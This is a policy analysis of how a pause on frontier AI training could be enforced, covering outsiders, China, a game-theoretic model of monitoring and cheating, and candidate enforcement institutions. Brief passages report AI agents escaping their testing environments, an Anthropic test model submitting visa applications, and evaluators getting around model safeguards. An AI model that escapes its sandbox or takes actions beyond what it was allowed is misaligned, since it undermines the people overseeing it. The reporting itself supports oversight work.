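Requiring a license to publish model weights could also violate the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government's licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. Courts may also protect weights less than source code, because weights are numbers that people can't read the way they read a program. A limit on how many chips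 a company uses for training would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't restrict what the company publishes.

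## Developers and countries outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it. A federal license would bind every developer in the United States, but neither can stop a developer in China. Even if the three companies in the earlier example all keep their six-month pause, a fourth that never signed can train a larger model, win customers who want the newest one, and hire researchers who don't want to wait. It also benefits if the pause prevents an accident. Strict enforcement among the signatories makes staying out more attractive, because an outsider can be sure that its rivals have stopped.

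### American companies that stay out

An outsider can overtake the signatories only if it has enough chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, a company needs about 160,000 H100 chips to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run within six months. The signatories could therefore ignore most start-ups, but not a company the size of Meta or xAI, neither of which accepted all of the EU's code of practice.

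The three companies could agree that the pause takes effect only once every American developer above a certain size has signed. No company would then have to stop while a large rival continued, but the last one to sign could block the agreement or demand better terms. If the other companies jointly boycotted the holdout, they would risk an antitrust suit. The AI Futures Project calls voluntary limits among companies "very fragile", since any frontier company could abandon them and restart the race.

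### Open-weight developers

A small developer can't afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but it can download a published one and continue training it with far less compute. If a developer outside the agreement published a model close to the frontier during the pause, anyone with a modest number of chips could develop it further.

Open models also raise the commercial cost of a pause. Customers pay for closed models largely because they are better than the free ones, and that advantage would shrink as open models improved during the pause. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as rapid adoption at home and the export of cheap, "good enough" open-source models, whereas the United States is betting on frontier capability. With China's strategy, Chinese companies could take customers from the signatories without overtaking their best models.

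Signatories can at least avoid helping developers outside the agreement by keeping the weights and training methods of their newest models private during the pause. This conflicts with the proposal to make companies publish their safety research.

### The argument about China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that it would give China the lead, as in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The argument depends on five claims: that Chinese developers would keep working, that they would not slow down, that the pause would last longer than the American lead, that the United States could not regain the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than a continued race.

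Chinese developers would probably continue training at first. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment". The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants development to be safe. President Xi Jinping has since called for cooperation on AI safety in a speech, which doesn't commit any Chinese company to stop training.

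Developers outside the agreement would be less likely to keep up their speed. According to the AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would gradually run out of things to copy.

Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". His argument limits the length of a pause but doesn't rule out a short one.

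The United States could also resume AI development. The AI Futures Project proposes that it speed up if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. American companies would still have their chips and staff, so they could resume quickly, provided someone noticed the danger in time.

The last claim is the hardest to test. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. Racing also carries a security risk. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is so weak that China could obtain superhuman AI right after one of them built it. A pause that gave companies time to improve their security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead.

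Altogether, the argument is strong against a long American halt that continues whatever China does. It is much weaker against six months.

### How large the American lead is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because, as the gap closes, China would have less left to learn from the United States and would have to rely on its own slower research.

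The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as a formula. If *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, then the time it takes to catch a halted leader is

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the formula implies that the follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31 percent in the next six. After a six-month pause, the United States would still be ahead by a little under two months of progress at its pre-pause speed. It could not pause again for the same length soon afterwards without risking the lead.

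Other estimates differ widely. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, although the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute. The think tank CNAS (2025) expected the capability gap to widen as export controls took effect. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, in which the American lead is 12 to 24 months if Washington closes loopholes in its export controls and Chinese developers are nearly level if it doesn't. Anthropic uses them to argue for stricter controls, so they aren't neutral forecasts.

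In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) looks at the American lead in compute because he thinks the lead in months is the wrong measure. He puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American and Chinese shares of compute at 77 and 12 percent, or a little over six to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use some of its lead for safety work and still keep pace afterwards. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

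Parrack envisions a slowdown in research while companies continue to sell AI services. He also considers a case in which China pools its compute in one project and the United States cannot. The nine-to-one ratio would then overstate the advantage of any single American company.

### Gan's model of an agreement

A longer pause would probably need China's agreement, and Gan models how long such an agreement could last. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind race each other unless both agree to pause. Under the agreement, both stop improving their AI models, continue safety research, and pay for monitoring that may reveal a secret advance.

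Gan gives each country these illustrative payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Suppose inspectors would discover it at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which to respond. The chance that the cheat escapes discovery is e^(−*mw*), so its average payoff is

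1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*).

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. But each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring and gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27.

The monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the countries need a response window of at least 6.89 months.

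Even if everyone complies with the pause, both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started a year in, and 5.74 months if it started two years in. From month 18.9 on, it would need less than 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring would cost more than the countries will pay.

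| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| A leader's secret project also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
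| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both countries. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Cheaper monitoring lets the countries buy more of it. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because by then the 36-month pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so that date isn't a predicted breakdown.

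### What drives Gan's result

The date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. He says the values he assigns to survival and to strategic control aren't based on evidence. Of the inputs he varies one at a time, monitoring costs and the growth of compute affect the date most, while doubling the length of the period of rapid AI progress barely changes it. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't independent evidence for them.

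Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the point where the first country paused. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes a leader that waits all 36 months. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that final milestone matters, the follower's cheating isn't decisive and the date of 18.9 months matters much less.

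The countries must also believe each other's threats to restart. Gan's simulation uses much higher risks than his illustrative ones, with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. A six-month pause would end before cooperation could hold.

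The model also leaves out false alarms. It covers only one round of decisions at a time, although repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. Its most convincing general result is probably that inspectors of a long pause need to get faster as the world's stock of chips grows.

Gan's simulations also apply to the domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed. In them, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the follower races and neither country slows down. The 70/25 rule for American companies would lower that risk to 41 percent, but a limit on monthly risk would raise it to 97 percent, and a rule that companies use only older models for research would raise it to 87 percent. The last two rules slow American companies most in the late, dangerous stages, when the follower can catch up with its own less careful program. These figures assume that the first country to finish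 can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the risk is 86 percent even under the 70/25 rule.

### Restricting chips and access to models

Export controls can't make a Chinese developer pause, but they can slow it down and give American companies more time. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises that to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or difficulty of either measure, so these results don't show whether protecting models is a better use of money than controlling chips.

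The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips tries to close one gap in the controls. It would also require licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to keep Chinese customers from using data centers there, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Enforcement is slow. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that in 2024 federal investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider search for companies diverting chips to China.

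AI companies can do more to prevent distillation themselves. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Decoder reports. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of them might have looked like the accounts of ordinary heavy users. Companies can check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and share what they find. During a pause, they could also withhold any stronger models they had already trained.

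Export controls might also be useful in negotiations, since China wants better chips. But if Washington supplied China with many more chips in return for joining, there would be less time to respond to cheating. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which avoids that problem but gives China less reason to sign.

### Clauses that respond to outsiders

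Navies faced a similar problem before the Second World War. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the size of battleships, but Japan refused to sign. The treaty let its members exceed the limits if a country outside it did. In 1938, after Japan would not say what it was building, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 instead of abandoning it.

A pause could work the same way. If an outsider trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap might rise to 2 × 10²⁷ for every signatory instead of disappearing. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar adjustment to its limit on risk. The United States would relax the limit if China accelerated and respond in kind if China introduced comparable rules. As with other exit clauses, an independent body would have to confirm the outsider's progress. Testing the outsider's public models would help but wouldn't reveal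 a stronger model kept for internal use.

An agreement can also put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Governments could likewise reserve advanced chips and cloud services for countries whose developers accepted a pause. This would work better on countries that depend on American suppliers than on China, which is building up its own suppliers.

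### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Many supporters of a halt want China to take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even the campaign group PauseAI mainly wants an international pause under a treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates that American pacing alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China pause for five years, much longer than Gan's baseline of 18.9 months.

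An agreement between states would be much harder to verify. The two governments would have to choose inspectors they both trusted and search for "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement's monitoring. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips. These idle chips would make a sudden race possible if the agreement collapsed. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to reduce that danger.

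The talks so far have been much more modest. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

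When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more encouraging, but "minimum guardrails" doesn't amount to a limit on training. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

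Neither government has announced a cap on training or a right to inspect the other's data centers. In a future pause, a government that suspected a secret training run could still use the incident channel to ask about it before restarting its own training, but it would have no way to check the answer.

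## Institutions that could act as the enforcer

A good enforcer of a pause would pass five tests:

1. It can see job records, chips and staff without the company's permission.
2. Its people understand what they are looking at.
3. It has legal power to impose a consequence that the company can't refuse.
4. It doesn't depend on the companies or on politicians for its money, its leaders' jobs or its staff's next jobs.
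5. It can act while the forbidden training is still under way.

The fifth test is stricter than it looks because a company that needs six months for a secret training run completes about 4 percent of it every week. If the enforcer takes a year to decide, the company will have finished training the model before the ruling.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation specializes in testing AI models for the US government. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the center test their major models before and after release. In 2025, its staff found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws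 within one business day.

But the center can't make a company sign such an agreement, keep to it or fix any problems. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, kept testing voluntary. It told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking skills to decide which ones qualify. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. Officials finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

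Testing before release also comes too late to enforce a pause on training, for the same reason that a license for release does.

The center has since lost some of its independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name that follows the president's order on terminology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If the center found a breach of a pause today, the public might never learn of it.

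Britain has a stronger version of the same institution. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025, it had tested over 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every one. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

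The institute still depends on the companies' cooperation. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute was still struggling to get early access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Access improved later that year, but the institute had no legal way to speed it up. It would be well suited to giving expert evidence in a dispute over a pause, but another body would have to rule on the dispute.

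### Agencies that can already punish companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can act very quickly, and it is one of the few agencies that can impose a multibillion-dollar loss with a letter. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Within a week, Nvidia said this would cost it up to $5.5 billion.

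The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports, has little independence from the administration. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and four months later the administration agreed to license those sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The bureau also has no power over American chips that an American company uses at home, so its main use in a domestic pause would be to stop signatories from moving their training abroad.

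The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, which would help it investigate a secret training run. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, and that formal demands were due within weeks. The commission does not appear to have announced a result.

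This is probably the most intrusive federal inquiry into the leading developers so far, but it also shows why the commission is hard to rely on. METR's staff work inside Anthropic, and an evaluator under investigation may become more careful about what it writes down. The commission is also slow, and took 16 months to settle its best-known privacy case against Facebook. In March 2025, Trump fired its two Democratic members, although the law let a president remove commissioners only for cause. A chair who wants to keep the job has good reason not to pursue a case the president opposes.

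State attorneys general don't work for the president, and voters elect most of them. They can demand records, enforce the California and New York AI laws, and negotiate settlements that a court will enforce. In 1998, 46 of them settled lawsuits against the largest cigarette makers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop several kinds of advertising. A similar settlement could turn an AI company's promise to pause into a court order, and executives who defied it would risk punishment for contempt.

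State attorneys general had a strong claim to bargain with in the 1998 tobacco settlement, because their states had spent billions treating smokers. They would need a comparable claim against an AI developer, perhaps over a serious hack. The tobacco lawsuits also took more than four years. California and Delaware already have some influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity, so a settlement with OpenAI could come sooner.

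### The Super Intelligence Force and oversight of the Accord

Trump does not appear to have appointed the ten-person committee he suggested for the Accord. On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force instead. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

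Stan notes that the Force has no budget or statutory authority, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and that does not include ruling on a breach of the pause.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it until February 12, 2027 (120 days) to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third could include questions that matter to a pause, such as who is responsible for a model that acts on its own.

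*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two more practical steps. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, which is the nearest thing to the oversight that Trump promised. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning, and the meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules.

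The Force's influence comes from its members' other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Ferguson can open investigations, and Michael's department buys AI. A company might take their requests seriously even if it had no legal duty to comply, but it would also wonder about their motives. Michael's department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in several of Anthropic's competitors.

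The Accord also doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, which attended the signing but declined to sign, Stan reports. Both run data centers that other developers rent, so an overseer would need their help to check training records.

### The cryptography request

The government may recently have tested how far informal pressure can go. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

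On December 3, The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the companies nor the agency had publicly confirmed or denied the request at the time.

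Two days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

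VandeHei wrote on December 6 that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause the research.

So the public doesn't know whether the agency made the request, what it covered, or whether anyone complied. Anthropic published several papers on cryptography at the end of November, but it could have finished the work before any request arrived. The NSA and the companies may know much more. But in a pause among several developers, each company would need to know that the others had stopped, and it couldn't learn that from a private understanding with an intelligence agency.

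The request, if it happened, was also easy to accept. Cryptography research earns these companies little money, and they don't want their customers' bank accounts emptied. A pause on frontier training would be harder to accept because it would delay their main product. The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint in cryptography before. In the 1980s, some academics sent it their papers for review before publication, but it couldn't stop those who declined from publishing, and strong encryption spread anyway.

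VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This may be better evidence of informal power than his other claim. He likens it to a secret regulatory regime and calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models.

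If this account is right, companies sometimes delay a release when the government asks. Their desire for federal contracts and favorable treatment on exports gives them strong reasons to agree. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain the standard they failed. Secrecy can keep real vulnerabilities from being exploited, but it also lets officials treat two companies differently without anyone noticing.

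### The dispute over who should decide

Trump would leave the decision to the companies. He said on the day of the Accord that "they understand that they have to self-police". A practical argument for this is that company leaders know what their models can do before anyone else does and can stop a training run with one order.

Karpf argues against leaving the decision to them, even if their intentions are good. In his view, the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

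Karpf argues that pay could compromise evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary to apply for a job there eventually. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluator as much as Anthropic would, the evaluator depends on them instead. A rule that bars evaluators from working for a developer for two years after an assignment could reduce the first problem, but it would also make recruiting them harder.

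Karpf makes a good case that company heads shouldn't judge themselves, and he wants the government to do it instead. He cites the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable, though that would depend on its current leadership. Officials whom the president can fire might not judge the companies fairly either. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing power would leave them less room for bias than a judgment about risk.

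In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, the lawyer Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts to propose what the government's role should be. She thinks Congress is unprepared, and points to the commissions that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She would require embedded independent reviewers right away, without waiting for the commission. Congress created the September 11 commission in November 2002 and passed the main law based on its report in December 2004. A similar process for AI would take just over two years, about four times as long as a six-month pause.

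Part of the disagreement over who should enforce a pause goes away if different people make different decisions. Elected officials have the best claim to set the level at which training must stop, because that is a political choice. Outside experts can do the technical work of counting chips and hours. A judge or arbitrator with no stake in the result should rule on whether a company cheated. Company heads would supply information for all three decisions but make none of them.

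### A self-regulatory organization

The securities industry has combined private expertise with public power since the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 of their representatives. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules.

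FINRA's power comes from membership. Federal law bars most brokers from doing business with the public unless they join, so a firm can't escape the rules by resigning. Members and their employees must hand over records and testify when FINRA asks. FINRA's staff bring charges before a panel of a professional hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

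FINRA's largest fine so far was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. A federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines. Firms pay mainly because FINRA can suspend or expel them if they don't, which would put them out of business.

An AI version would need a similar law. Congress could forbid companies outside the organization from training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The organization would write technical rules, send inspectors to data centers and bring cases against members, and a federal agency would supervise it. The company that started training in March would face suspension, after which it would be illegal to continue. Without such a law, an expelled company could legally keep training.

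Government supervision would also help protect a pause from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers could not face an antitrust suit over fixed commissions that the SEC had the power to supervise. Congress could write similar protection into a law on AI pauses.

FINRA has thousands of members, but the frontier AI industry has perhaps half a dozen companies. Two panel members from the industry would usually come from the accused company's direct competitors. If one company left the market, the organization might lose a fifth of its income. A law could require outsiders to hold a majority on the board and every panel, and could set fees by formula so that no member could threaten to withhold money.

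Private regulators can also miss misconduct at the firms they oversee. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined the brokerage firm of Bernard Madoff, who had served on the predecessor's board, but did not discover his enormous fraud.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court also made expulsion slower by holding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI organization would face the same argument, but its rules could still let it ask a judge for an immediate halt while the case continued.

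### Certified verifiers and insurers

A state could certify private verifiers to do the inspecting. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. For a pause, the verifier would certify that a company's training had stayed below the cap. A company that lost its certificate could also lose its legal protection, but the verifier couldn't stop a training run unless the law or a contract gave it that power.

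Private verification's greatest weakness is that companies usually choose their own verifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they would not depend on the company under review.

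There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly put some of these factories under a different system. The researchers assigned each of them an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A developer's chip records are harder to check than smoke, but the same three changes would be easy to copy. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment would help less, and the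 repeat measurements would probably matter most.

Insurers have their own financial reasons to inspect what they insure. American boiler insurers have sent out inspectors since the 1860s because preventing explosions reduces the claims they have to pay.

The threat of a higher premium or a canceled policy is currently too small to enforce a pause. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another person put the figure much lower. Even if a company were certain to need the full $300 million, losing that coverage would cost it less than a sixth of the $2 billion it would gain by cheating in the earlier example. Insurers are also wary of covering AI, and several large ones asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude it from their policies.

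An insurer's interests also differ from those of the other signatories. It wants to avoid paying claims, and a secret training run that harms nobody costs it nothing. Insurance would put much more pressure on developers if a law required every frontier developer to carry several billion dollars of coverage, and if policies had to make a breach of the pause grounds for suspending that coverage.

### A new agency or an international inspectorate

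A new federal agency could, in principle, pass all but the last test. Congress could give it inspectors, the power to suspend licenses, and salaries high enough to compete for experts, but setting it up would take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010 and announced its first enforcement action in July 2012. An agency that only counted chips could start sooner, especially if it took over staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

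An AI agency's independence would depend partly on the courts. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this. Congress could protect an AI agency in other ways, such as letting it fund itself from license fees and giving the courts and state attorneys general a role when it failed to act.

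An agreement that included China would need an international inspectorate. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how to design one, but their comparison of eight proposals indicates what it would do. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and four require an authority's approval before training. In the strictest arrangement they discuss, every relevant chip sits in a monitored building with tamper-proof cameras and devices that measure power and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the operator could shut down the whole building.

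The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't punish it. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so either could block a penalty for breaking an AI agreement. In practice, an inspectorate for the two countries would detect a breach, and the other side could respond by resuming its own training.

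### What could be ready in months

Companies that wanted a pause in early 2027 could enforce it through existing institutions and laws. Each company would sign its own contract with the same independent trustee, deposit money and agree to an injunction if it broke the pause. Evaluators would count chips and hours and report to the trustee. Each company would also write the pause into the safety framework that California and New York law requires, so that the attorneys general of both states could sue over a breach.

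The evaluators could probably be in place by spring, judging by how quickly METR started at Anthropic. The contracts might take longer, because the companies' lawyers would want protection from antitrust suits. The president could provide it through a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

This arrangement would work best for companies that sincerely want a pause and mainly need assurance that the others will pause too. It would be less effective against a company that decided partway through to try to win the race, since that company could keep training for weeks while it contested the injunction.

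Compulsory membership, inspections without consent and the power to suspend training all need a statute. A state might act before Congress does. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. On the same schedule, a bill introduced this December and passed next year could take effect in January 2028. A law could also build on the private arrangement by certifying the trustee's evaluators as verifiers and giving an agency the power to act on their reports.

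The table compares how well each candidate could enforce a pause on training at an American company. The ratings for bodies that don't exist yet assume they would be competently designed.

| Candidate | Access to information | Technical skill | Power to stop or punish training | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only by agreement | High, but few staff | None | Weak, with staff reporting to the White House | Weeks for a test |
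| Export-control bureau | Good on exported chips | Good on chips | Only over exports | Weak | Days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can compel records | Limited | Mainly against deception | Strong from companies, weak from the president | A year or more |
| State attorneys general | Can compel records | Limited | Small fines, perhaps an injunction | Strong from the president | Months to years |
| Super Intelligence Force | Planned incident reports | Borrowed from agencies | None of its own | Weak | Days for a warning |
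| National Security Agency | By agreement | High | Informal pressure | Weak from the president | Weeks |
| Self-regulatory organization | Good, as a condition of membership | High | Strong if the law requires membership | Depends on its board | Weeks, after a statute |
| Certified private verifiers | Good if guaranteed by law or contract | High | Can withdraw a certificate | Good if companies don't choose or pay them | Days to report |
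| Insurers | As the policy allows | Still developing | Can cancel a policy | Strong from politicians, weaker from customers | Weeks |
| New federal agency | Good | Has to recruit | Strong | Depends on the statute and the courts | Days, after a year or more of setup |
| International inspectorate | As the treaty allows | Has to recruit | Depends on member states | Divided among governments | Years to set up |
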